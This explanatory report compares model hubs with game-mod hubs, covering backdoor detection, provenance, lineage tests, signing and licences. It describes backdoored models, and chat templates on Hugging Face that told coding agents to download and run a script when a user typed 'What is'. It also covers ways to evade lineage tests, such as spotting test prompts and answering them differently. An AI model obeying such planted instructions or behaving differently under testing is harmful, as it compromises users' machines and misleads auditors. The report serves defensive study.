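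Differences in training settings caused false alarms on 2 of 6 clean models. A correction eliminated them, but six models is a very small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 40%, a test of six clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Results on small models also may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites work on poisoned adapters in which detection was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

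### Obscured code and unreadable weights

Mod reviewers also face deliberate concealment. A modder can scramble a program's names and text or, as with fractureiser, include only a few lines that download the harmful part later. But most legitimate mods don't need scrambled code, so a hub can treat it as suspicious or refuse it. A reviewer can also run the mod in an isolated environment and watch which files it opens and which servers it contacts, although this may also miss a delayed attack.

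None of this helps much with weights, which are just as unreadable in an honest model.

There may also be a theoretical limit to what inspection can find. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can construct a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors installed through poisoned training data should be recoverable, because training can install only what it can learn. If that is right, most derivatives are easier to check than the proofs suggest, but a hub can't tell from a file how somebody produced it.

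### Attacks seen in use

The backdoors described so far are researchers' demonstrations. The closest known case on a public hub is the five malicious models that Hugging Face disabled in November 2026. Düzgün (2026) found them by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories and reported them in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small script in the model file that formats each prompt before the model receives it.

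ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that three of the models told coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is". This works like a backdoor with a very common trigger, but the instruction was in the template, where a scanner can read it. The other two models contained a Windows trojan, stored after the weights. A later change to their templates made them begin every reply with a command that would unpack and run the trojan.

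A scan for altered templates and hidden programs can't show how many models have backdoors in their weights. There seems to be no public record of anyone using a weight backdoor against a model hub's users. Attackers may have easier methods, or nobody may have noticed such an attack.

### What a hub could check, and the cost

The easiest check is to compare each chat template with the base model's and review any unexplained difference. The hub has to repeat this check after every update. According to Faisal, the two models with the trojan were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, but the attackers did not activate their templates until 26 November.

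A refusal test is also affordable. Hugging Face's growth since December 2024 works out at roughly 3,000 models a day. Suppose they were all language models small enough for one GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs them. If loading a model takes two minutes and the GPU then produces 50 short answers a second, a test of 500 harmful requests takes 130 seconds. The daily total is

3,000 × 130 seconds ≈ 108 hours

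Five GPUs could do that. Testing all 3.27 million existing models once would take about 118,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $236,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Searching for triggers costs hundreds of times as much as the refusal test. Hughes and colleagues' method needs 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million answers per model, which would take 20 hours at the same speed. Searching every new upload would keep about 2,500 GPUs busy. The speeds and price are assumptions, but any similar ones would also give a ratio in the hundreds. The largest models would cost much more to test.

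A hub could therefore run the refusal test on every language model and run the search only on those with the most downloads or the most derivatives. Lineage records would help identify these models. Searching 1,000 models would cost about $40,000 on the same assumptions.

Checking false alarms also takes staff time. If the hub searched every upload, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 30 false alarms a day. When a scanner finds a likely trigger, a reviewer can type it in and see how the model responds, but a suspicion score alone leaves little to check. Some alarms would be correct but harmless, because researchers publish backdoored models for others to study. The hub could label those models clearly so that nobody merges one by mistake.

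The model's page should report results as measurements, such as the share of test requests that the derivative and its base each refused. A "safe" badge would overstate what any of these tests can establish. Deployers can also protect themselves without finding the trigger by limiting what an agent may do and checking each command before it runs. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect the agent's calls to other software because the theft shows up there and not in the reply.

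## Tracing where a derivative came from

A hub that finds a backdoor in one model needs to know which other models descend from it, and a user who downloads a model with a famous name needs to know whether the famous company published it. Provenance covers who published a file, what they made it from and what they changed, and a true answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A company may publish a model under its own name without mentioning whose model it started from, and an uploader may name the right base model but not the poisoned data used to train the new one.

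### Credits, manifests and stolen mods

A mod hub doesn't check the credits an uploader gives, but it has better records of what a mod depends on. A mod's page can list the other mods it needs, and a modpack comes with a manifest, a file that lists every mod in the pack. CurseForge's manifests give a project number and a file number for each mod. Modrinth's also give hashes, so the launcher (the program that installs the pack) can reject a file that has changed. These lists are usually accurate because the launcher can't install the pack without them.

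An accurate list can still include something harmful. In the fractureiser outbreak, attackers took over modpack authors' accounts and added malicious mods to the packs' dependencies, according to a summary from KTH, a Swedish university. The modpack authors didn't notice the archived updates.

A thief can get around the credits more simply, by downloading a mod from one site and uploading it to another under a new title and author name. The second hub could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but only if it had the original's hash, which may be held by a rival site. Packing the same files into a new archive also changes the archive's hash, since archives record dates and compression settings. The hub can hash the files inside instead, but the thief can change those hashes by re-saving a picture or adding a blank line to a script. Upload dates help to show who came first, unless the thief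 uploaded the mod to the second hub before its creator did.

The mods that the fractureiser attackers re-uploaded also had different hashes from the originals, because the attackers had added code. Other malicious uploads imitate only a mod's name. MMPA's *overview sep 23* (2023), from a group that tracks malware in *Minecraft* mods, describes CurseForge uploads that had names very similar to existing mods but barely any working code. These uploads installed a program that let the attackers control the user's computer. Comparing files would not have linked them to the mods they imitated, though comparing titles might have.

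### The base-model field

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the base model in a field on the model card and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. The site uses these entries to link each model to its parents and children. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite earlier research in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parentage, though some of those models were presumably trained from scratch and have no parent.

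Other metadata fields are just as incomplete. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The reuse method is the technique used to make the derivative from its parent model.

Many uploaders who skip the field still mention the base in their description. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on 2,055 derivatives whose cards no longer had the field. The program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance, and the first was the correct base in 54.2% of cases. A trained system that predicted links from the rest of the hub's family graph ranked the correct base first in 44.2%. A hub could therefore suggest a base to many uploaders and ask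 them to confirm it. This would help uploaders who forget to fill in the field, but it would not identify the base when someone deliberately keeps its name out of the card.

### The family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these declared links. It covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models and links parents to children in family trees. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 known descendants. Eighteen were its direct children, of which 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, but the tree reached five generations. Some other lines of descent on Hugging Face were nearly 40 generations long.

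The researchers then measured how much related models resemble each other. They treated each model's metadata (its tags for task, language, licence and so on) as a rough equivalent of DNA and calculated how far two models' terms overlapped, giving rare terms more weight. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same base were, on average, more like each other than either was like the base. Random changes by each fine-tuner should produce the opposite result, because the two fine-tunes would differ from each other by both sets of changes.

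Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuners tend to change the same things in the same direction. Derivatives often list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and move to more permissive licences. Software may explain part of the pattern, since popular training programs write some of the tags and text automatically. About 30% of derivatives' model cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Either way, two models with similar descriptions may share a parent, so the similarity doesn't show that one came from the other.

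Model cards also get shorter by about half from parent to child, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. Someone who picks a model several generations down therefore tends to get the least information, even though that model has the longest history.

The study covers only relationships that uploaders declared. It can't show how many fine-tuners hide their base model or whether hidden derivatives differ from declared ones.

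### Why a fine-tune has an unrelated hash

Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in no useful pattern. Comparing hashes can therefore show whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are.

A hash works well for checking that a download is complete and unaltered, but it is useless for tracing descent. Fine-tuning a model, merging it, compressing it or converting it to another format changes the file, and the new file's hash has no visible connection to the old one. Comparing the hashes of a base model and its derivative therefore can't show that the two are related.

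### What a signature proves

A digital signature connects a hash to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) dates version 1.0 to April 2025. The specification's reference software works with Sigstore, a free signing system. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, a Sigstore publisher proves their identity by logging in to an existing account. The software then signs the hashes of the files and records the signature and identity in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature and identity.

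*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) names two benefits of signing a file, neither of which depends on what the file does. Users can automatically check that nobody has altered the file, and attackers find it harder to impersonate a trusted publisher.

When *Minecraft* players asked why mods weren't signed, the volunteers who investigated the fractureiser virus replied that a signed virus is still a virus. They also warned that signatures would not prevent tampering if anyone could sign with their own key, because a virus could remove the creator's signature from a mod, add its code and sign the mod again. Fractureiser already contained code to remove signatures. The volunteers thought that checking signatures online against a known source was somewhat more promising, because the player's software could then check that a signature came from the expected signer.

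Both objections apply to models. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model can still sign it with a valid signature. A re-signed copy will also pass unless the user's software requires a particular publisher's signature. An attacker who steals a trusted publisher's account may also be able to sign as that publisher, though the public log would at least let the real owner see a signature they didn't make.

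A publisher also has to decide what to sign. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting were still asking which of a model's files a hash should cover, and how anyone could know that a "Llama" on Hugging Face was really Llama. The attacks on Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that a signature should cover every file that affects what runs, because the attackers put some of the malicious code in a script beside the weights and some instructions in a chat template.

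### Compressed copies and their sources

Signing is especially limited for compressed models. Meta or Alibaba may sign the original, but people who run models at home usually download a smaller copy made by a third party. The third party can sign that copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that this signature only proves who made the copy. Nothing connects the copy to the original, and the signature is just as valid if the third party inserted a backdoor during compression.

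Repeating the compression and comparing hashes can prove the connection. Similar checks already work for most packages in Debian, an open-source version of Linux. In continuous tests, independent rebuilds of more than 96% of them produce identical files. To find out how many compressed models anyone could check this way, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that were suitable, none had a full record of how the publisher had made the file.

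The main gap was the computing environment, which can affect the result. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change how the software scales a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. As a result, two honest people who compress the same model on different computers may get different hashes.

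The researchers tried to recreate files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. When they added two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They also found a setting publishers could adopt that gave identical results on all the systems they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure.

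Even then, an exact match would verify only the compression. If the original had a backdoor, compressing it without tampering would reproduce the backdoor. Fine-tuning is also much harder to repeat than compression, because it takes more computing power and requires the training data.

### Component lists

A component list puts such details in a form software can read. CycloneDX, a standard for listing the parts of a program, has a version for machine learning. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, proposes recording the hashes of the source weights, the compressed model and the compression tool. A company could use lists like these to search everything it runs for a bad component.

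Ajibode and colleagues argue that such lists will remain theoretical while the basic information is missing, so they tried to infer it. Most language models come with a configuration file, which the usual software needs to load them. Fine-tuners often remove general settings from this file and add task-specific ones. The researchers trained a program to predict missing fields from the names of these settings and the model's tags. It identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. When they used it to fill in missing reuse methods, the number of traceable chains rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

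A hub could suggest these predictions to uploaders, but it should label unconfirmed ones as guesses. A deceptive uploader can edit the configuration file as easily as the model card.

A modpack won't install properly if its manifest lists the wrong mods, so its creator has a reason to keep the list accurate. A LoRA adapter likewise needs its base model, which its settings file normally names. But a merged model runs just as well without a list of its parents, so the uploader has no practical reason to keep one accurate. Outsiders therefore need a way to examine the model itself.

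### Testing the weights

Lineage tests look for traces of a common origin. Training begins with random weights, so *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models could have come from separate random starts.

The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Shuffling the rows doesn't change the model's output if the next matrix is reordered to match. Two models trained from separate random starts therefore have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tune and its base model do, because further training adjusts each unit where it is.

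The researchers first pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that make the rows as similar as possible overall. They then calculate how well the positions agree:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. If every unit is paired with the one in the same position, each d is 0 and r is 1. For independent models, r is usually close to 0. The researchers convert r into a p-value, the probability of getting agreement at least this strong if the models were independent. They then combine the p-values from all the layers.

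They tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, giving 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. Unrelated pairs gave unremarkable p-values. The test linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it, despite further training on 750 billion tokens along the way. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

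Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In these models, each hidden unit has a row in two different matrices, and anyone disguising the model has to shuffle both in the same way. The second test pairs the units twice, once using each matrix's activity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Its output is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved much as one should on the 141 unrelated pairs of models and was still near zero for the related ones. The test also worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

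A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. Release dates may settle that. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to learn more from the weights alone by distinguishing models of independent origin, models from the same series and models with a shared base. Heavily modified models remain hard for many methods to trace. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that extensive further training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, can change the weights enough to weaken weight-based fingerprints.

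### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge has several parents, and a user may want to know how much came from each. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, modelDNA, that can estimate this. It reads a sample of the weights, 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions. Suppose that x₀ is the sample from the base, x₁ and x₂ are the samples from two fine-tunes, and y is the sample from the merge. Then

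y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

and the tool looks for the values of β₁ and β₂ that fit best. Subtracting the base is essential. Two fine-tunes of one base have almost identical weights, so a direct comparison can't separate their contributions, but the changes that each fine-tuner made are usually quite different.

The creator of Monarch-7B, a merged model, had published the proportions of its three parents as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but still labelled the result "ambiguous" because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The estimates also depend on which possible parents the user lists. When the researchers tested a descendant of Monarch-7B without listing its true parent, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent, which reflects the model's ancestry rather than how it was made.

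For ordinary parentage, modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the true false-positive rate were 2.8% per comparison, 107 comparisons would produce no false positives about one time in 20. The tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent" with descent, and it gives no verdict when the evidence is middling. This caution seems right, because somebody may use the result to publicly accuse a company of copying.

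### Testing the outputs

Often a company offers a model only through an app or a programming interface, so the weights aren't available. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and record the first token of each answer. The agreement, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

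Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the researchers compare the suspect with several control models that can't be its ancestors. The possible parent has to agree with the suspect significantly more than every control does. For each control, they use a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where μ_c is the control's agreement with the suspect, p is the average of μ and μ_c, and T is the number of prompts. A larger z means a smaller p-value. Each extra control is another chance of a fluke, so the p-values have to pass stricter limits than the usual 0.05. With three controls, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/3, the next no more than 0.05/2, and the largest no more than 0.05.

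Suppose a suspect agrees with its possible parent on 52% of prompts. The table shows invented results for three controls.

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | p-value with 1,000 prompts | p-value with 3,000 prompts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| B | 43% | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| C | 49% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 prompts, the difference between 52% and 49% could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that the suspect came from the possible parent. The same percentages from 3,000 prompts are enough for a positive result.

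A larger sample isn't always better. If the suspect and the possible parent were unrelated but had learned from similar text, they might agree slightly more than the suspect and control C do. A large sample would detect that real difference, and the tester would mistake it for descent. When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts in their experiments, they found more of the true derivatives but also made more false accusations.

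Across two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. But 383 of the 531 models in the second collection were derivatives, and a larger share of the positive results would be wrong if most of the models tested were not. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. A medical model will naturally agree with another medical model more than with a general one.

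### Distillation and disguise

Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model can start from its own random weights and share none with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent. Output tests may show a resemblance, but they can't easily establish whether it comes from distillation or from similar training data.

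A developer can make a model's derivatives easier to trace by adding a fingerprint before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes one that affects how a model organises its answers on a chosen subject. The fingerprint remained detectable after distillation, even when only 5% of the training examples concerned that subject. This method can't help trace derivatives of the many models already released without a fingerprint.

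Merging probably weakens output tests too, since a merged model's answers may only partly resemble each parent's. Deliberate disguise is harder still. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect's maker isn't trying to evade the test, and so does *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that also works from outputs. A company could add a little noise to the first words of its answers, or recognise strange test prompts and treat them differently. Lineage tests are much better at catching careless people than those who expect an investigation, so a negative result shouldn't clear anyone who had a motive to hide a model's origin.

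### Undeclared bases

Disputes over undeclared base models have usually depended on volunteers. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and found a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir report that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, so 0.927 is suspicious, but less damning than if unrelated models scored near zero. Huawei denied that it had built its model from Alibaba's. The analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

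The facts are clearer in the case of Cursor, the American company behind a popular coding tool. Sina's *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* (2026) recounts that Cursor launched its Composer 2 model as its own work, and that developers soon discovered it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, also reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor could truthfully say that it had published Composer 2 and trained it further, but customers who heard only that would not have learned which model the company had started from.

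The base model mattered even to people who had no complaints about the model's performance. In November 2026, a report by two US House committees disclosed that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Customers with the same concern can't act on it unless they know which products contain such models. Failing to declare the base may also breach its licence.

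### Impostors, tainted parents and recalls

Provenance tools should help most against impersonation. If OpenAI had signed all its models and download programs had required its signature, the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 would have failed the check. The programs have to require the signature because users accustomed to unsigned models won't notice a missing one. A hub could build the check into its own software and display the result beside the publisher's name.

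They can also make recalls possible. During the fractureiser outbreak, CurseForge kept a public list of infected projects and added to it as investigators found more. Security researchers publish hashes for the same purpose. *Better MC (Modpack Series)*, a record of the attack on that modpack, lists several hashes that players can use to find a bad file whatever its name.

A hash list would find exact copies of a backdoored model but none of its fine-tunes. For those, a hub has to follow the declared links, and one missing link hides everything below it. Suppose each uploader declares the parent with probability q. The hub can trace a descendant k steps away with probability

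qᵏ

If q is 0.8, the hub can trace 80% of the children but only 51% of the great-grandchildren. If q is 0.4, it can trace only 6% of the great-grandchildren.

A lineage test avoids this problem because it compares each descendant directly with the tainted model. Bin Adil and Aamir report that modelDNA takes about two minutes per model. At that speed, scanning all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 109,000 hours, or a month and a half on 100 computers. The tool couldn't read some of them, though, and many aren't language models. Staff would also have to review the matches. A derivative may have lost its parent's backdoor, particularly in a merge, so a match is a reason to warn users and test the model rather than delete it at once.

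Provenance records help much less against people who are open about what they have made. Thousands of safety-stripped models on Hugging Face are tagged as such, and many correctly name their base model. Better records would help a company avoid these models, but they would also help people seeking such a model choose the most capable base. A hub's records also cannot cover models that people alter and use at home.

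Signatures can't identify someone who signs with a throwaway account. A hub could require everyone to prove their identity, but this would drive away harmless hobbyists who prefer to stay anonymous, and some harmful uploaders would move to a less strict site. For an adapter that makes nude pictures of a private person, a complete record might list the base model, the twenty training photographs and the account that uploaded the adapter. The record would help the person in the photographs only if the hub acted on it or somebody could connect the account to its owner.

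## Licences and what they pass on to derivatives

A fine-tuner who knows which base model they started from can find the terms that apply to the result in that model's licence. The licence permits people to do things that copyright law normally reserves for the owner, such as copying a work, changing it and publishing the changed version. This permission usually has conditions, and someone who ignores them may be infringing copyright, just as if they had no licence.

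A licence can also be a contract. A developer who relies on a contract can act only against people who agreed to it, whereas a copyright owner can act against anyone who copies the work, including someone who got it third-hand and never saw the licence. The victim of a sexual deepfake usually has no claim under the model's licence either way, because they own no rights in the model and made no agreement with its developer.

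Owners can often enforce a licence without suing. *Killjoy DMCA* (2018) suggests that open-source developers send a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to the company hosting the infringing copy. The host normally removes the file to keep its own legal protection, even if the uploader lives abroad.

A takedown notice can remove a repository before any court has examined the claim. In June 2020 a notice took down Yarn, a shared repository that helps *Minecraft* modders read the game's code. *Update 24/6/2020* (2020), from Fabric, the project that runs Yarn, called the notice fraudulent but warned that the repository might stay offline for two to three weeks. Yarn's contributors had to wait, though players and most modders could carry on as usual.

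### Who controls a player-made level

The leading American case on mods concerns *Duke Nukem 3D*, a 1996 shooting game that came with a level editor. Its publisher, FormGen, encouraged players to post their levels online. Micro Star, a software distributor, downloaded 300 of them and sold them on a CD called *Nuke It*. A federal appeals court ruled against Micro Star in *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc.* (Kozinski, 1998).

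The level files listed which object went where, and the game fetched each picture from its own library. Because the files contained none of the game's pictures, Micro Star argued that it had copied nothing protected. Kozinski answered that the protected work was the story of Duke Nukem, and that the new levels were sequels, which only the copyright owner may authorise. He added that a book about Duke would infringe for the same reason, even without pictures.

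Micro Star also relied on an earlier case about the Game Genie, a device that let players temporarily change a Nintendo game. The court had found no infringement there because the altered display disappeared when the game ended. Kozinski found the level files different because they recorded each new level in exact detail, much as sheet music records a melody.

Micro Star also claimed that FormGen had given permission by supplying the editor. But FormGen's licence required players to offer their levels to others "solely for free", and Kozinski found that FormGen could encourage free levels without giving up its right to profit from them. The court ordered a preliminary injunction against the CD because FormGen was likely to win at trial.

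A publisher can therefore hand out tools, invite players to make mods and still forbid the sale of those mods. The players who made the 300 levels were not parties to the case, and the court did not decide who owned their contributions. Some publishers settle ownership in their own terms. The law firm WSGR, in *Are Gaming Companies Maddened by Mods or Embracing Them?* (2020), reports that Blizzard updated its policy that year to make clear that it owns every custom game players make with its tools. Blizzard had earlier spent years disputing the ownership of *Defense of the Ancients* with Valve. Meta's Llama licences instead let fine-tuners own the modifications they make.

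A LoRA adapter resembles the *Duke Nukem* level files, since it contains none of the base model's weights and does nothing without them. The court's reasoning may still not apply, because *Duke Nukem* has a character and a plot that a level can continue, while it is unclear whether a model's weights contain anything that copyright protects.

### How one contributor stopped Bukkit

Bukkit was a volunteer project that let *Minecraft* server operators add plug-ins. Its contributors released their code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence. Anyone may use and change GPL code, but anyone who distributes a program containing it must offer the whole program's source code under the same terms.

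In August 2014 Bukkit's leader announced that development would end. PC Gamer's *Minecraft Bukkit team lead tries to end development, but Mojang steps in* reports that Mojang, the developer of *Minecraft*, then revealed that it had bought Bukkit more than two years earlier. The next month Wesley Wolfe, who had written over 23,000 lines of the code, sent takedown notices against CraftBukkit (the version that servers ran) and related projects such as Spigot. According to Maxo-Texas in *DMCA Claim Over GPL Non-Compliance Shuts Off Minecraft Plug-Ins*, the notices halted development.

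Wolfe argued that CraftBukkit combined GPL code with Mojang's server code, which Mojang refused to release under the GPL. In Wolfe's view, nobody could therefore meet the licence's conditions, and distributing Wolfe's contributions infringed copyright. Mojang replied that CraftBukkit did not include its official server software. A petition, *Stop the DMCA takedown of the Bukkit and Spigot Minecraft Server platforms*, also quotes Mojang as arguing that Wolfe gave the contributions freely and remained bound by the open-source licences. The DMCA notices took effect, and no court ever ruled on the dispute.

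Mojang bought the Bukkit project without acquiring every contributor's copyright, so one contributor could still stop distribution. A merged model could have the same problem. If ten people made the models it combines, and each holds rights in their own changes, any of them might object to the merge.

Spigot's developers responded with a tool that builds the server on the user's own computer, so they no longer had to distribute the combined program. Others adopted the idea, including BuiltByBit, a marketplace for *Minecraft* add-ons, whose *Server Jar Policy* requires sellers to supply server software as patches that contain none of Mojang's code.

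Model makers have done much the same. In 2023 the makers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Meta's first Llama model, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain Meta's weights separately and add the differences to get a working model. This avoids distributing someone else's file, but it may not avoid a copyright claim, since Micro Star lost even though the level files contained only the players' additions.

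### Permission that a publisher can withdraw

Many publishers tolerate mods without formally licensing them. OpenIV, a program for opening and editing the files of *Grand Theft Auto V*, had been available for years when its developers received a legal demand from Take-Two, the game's publisher, on 5 June 2017. The developers believed they could win in court, but they stopped distributing OpenIV because they did not want to spend months only to get back to where they had started. PC Gamer's *GTA modding tool OpenIV shuts down due to cease and desist* quotes Rockstar Games, the developer owned by Take-Two, as saying that OpenIV enabled malicious mods that people used to harass players online.

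Players gathered over 78,000 signatures on a protest petition and gave the game some of its lowest review scores on Steam, according to GameSpot's *GTA 5 Parent Company Backs Off On Modding Takedown As Fans Intervene*. On 23 June Rockstar published a new policy, reproduced in Game Informer's *Rockstar Updates Support Page With Clearer Statement On Grand Theft Auto Modding* (2017), stating that Take-Two would generally not take legal action over single-player, non-commercial mods that respected other people's intellectual property. GamesIndustry.biz's *Rockstar* reported that an updated OpenIV was available again.

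The protest saved the tool but gave modders no legal right. eTeknix's *Rockstar Clarifies GTA V Mod Position* highlights the policy's warning that it is not a licence. The current version, in Rockstar Games' *PC Single-Player Mods*, also excludes new stories, missions and maps, so Take-Two offers no assurance to a modder who gives away a new mission.

A formal open-source licence is much harder to withdraw. When Electronic Arts released code from *Command & Conquer* under the GPL, modders gained the right to change it and sell the result, provided they shared their source code. The Apache licence, which many model developers use, is expressly irrevocable for anyone who follows its conditions. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model but can't withdraw the licence from one it has already released, however people use it.

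### Paid mods and two permission cultures

Some disagreements about who owned mods stayed hidden while mods were shared for free. They surfaced as early as 1994, when the publisher WizardWorks sold *D!ZONE*, a collection of about 900 *Doom* mods. Fuller recounts in *A Perspective on Modding and Ownership* that many modders had explicitly refused permission, and that the collection still outsold *Doom II* for a time. Instead of suing, *Doom*'s developer, id Software, paid modders to make official collections that could compete with it.

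In April 2015 Valve and Bethesda let modders sell their work for *Skyrim* on Steam Workshop. The modder received 25% of the price, Valve 30% and Bethesda 45%. One of the first mods on sale, a fishing mod by Chesko, used free animation work by another modder, Fore, who had not agreed to its sale. Chesko withdrew the mod. After four days of protest, Valve and Bethesda ended the scheme and refunded buyers.

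Some players did not want to pay for what had been free, but the fishing mod exposed a harder problem. Modders had borrowed from one another under informal understandings, few of which covered what should happen if somebody made money. Bethesda avoided this problem with Creation Club, which pays selected modders to make new content that the company approves and sells. Fuller welcomes the payment but objects that modders still do not own their work, and suggests letting them own mods that they label as unofficial.

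Modders also disagree about permission when no money is involved. Some think the author should decide who may alter, reuse or re-upload a mod. They want credit, and they do not want to answer complaints about somebody else's broken version. Others think anyone should be free to build on published mods, so that a useful mod survives after its author loses interest. The modder Wrye compared the first attitude to a parlour, where visitors admire the owner's things without touching them, and the second to a cathedral that many people build together.

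Nexus Mods accommodates both open and restrictive attitudes to reuse by letting each author state whether others may modify the mod, reuse its contents or upload it elsewhere. Civitai has similar settings, including ones for whether users may share merges of a model and whether those merges may carry different permissions. On Hugging Face the open attitude is more common, and fine-tuners seldom ask for permission beyond what the licence gives.

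### When Nexus Mods stopped deleting files

In July 2021 Nexus Mods announced that it would archive files when their authors tried to delete them. An archived file disappears from the mod's page, but players can still download it as part of a collection, a list of mods that the site installs together. Nexus Mods was about to introduce collections, some of which contain hundreds of mods, and deleting one file could break a collection for everyone who wanted to install it.

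Suppose a collection has 200 mods and authors delete 0.5% of all mods each year. If the deletions are independent, the chance that the collection is still complete after a year is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Authors who objected had about a month to ask for the deletion of everything they had uploaded, and some well-known ones did so and left. They complained that the site was taking away their only way to withdraw work they no longer stood behind, or to protest against the site itself. Players and collection makers had a strong interest in keeping the files available, because they had relied on what the authors chose to publish. Nexus Mods put their interest first, but the one-month exit at least gave authors warning before the new rule applied to their old uploads.

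Deleted models cause similar trouble. In August 2024 Runway removed its copy of the popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and programs that fetched it by name stopped working until their makers changed the address. Users could lawfully upload a replacement because the model's licence allowed redistribution. Players can't lawfully do the same for a mod whose author forbids re-uploading, so a mod hub has more reason than a model hub to keep its own archive.

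However, an archive should not keep everything. If a hub archived a backdoored model because other projects depended on it, those projects would keep downloading the backdoor. A hub can protect dependent projects by keeping models that their authors later want to withdraw, and still delete malware, illegal material and files that behave dangerously.

### What different model licences require

The table compares four kinds of licence that developers use for open-weight models.

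| Kind of licence | Example | Limits on use | What someone who publishes a derivative must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT | None | Include the licence text and existing notices |
| Copyleft | GPL | None | Use the same licence and offer the source |
| Responsible-use | OpenRAIL-M | A list of forbidden uses | Include the same restrictions in binding terms |
| Company | Llama | A use policy, and separate permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama" |

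Copyleft and responsible-use licences both apply to derivatives of a work. Copyleft passes on the freedom to use and change the work and prohibits extra restrictions, whereas a responsible-use licence passes on its restrictions. Nobody can fully comply with both in a single merged model, because copyleft forbids adding the restrictions that the responsible-use licence requires.

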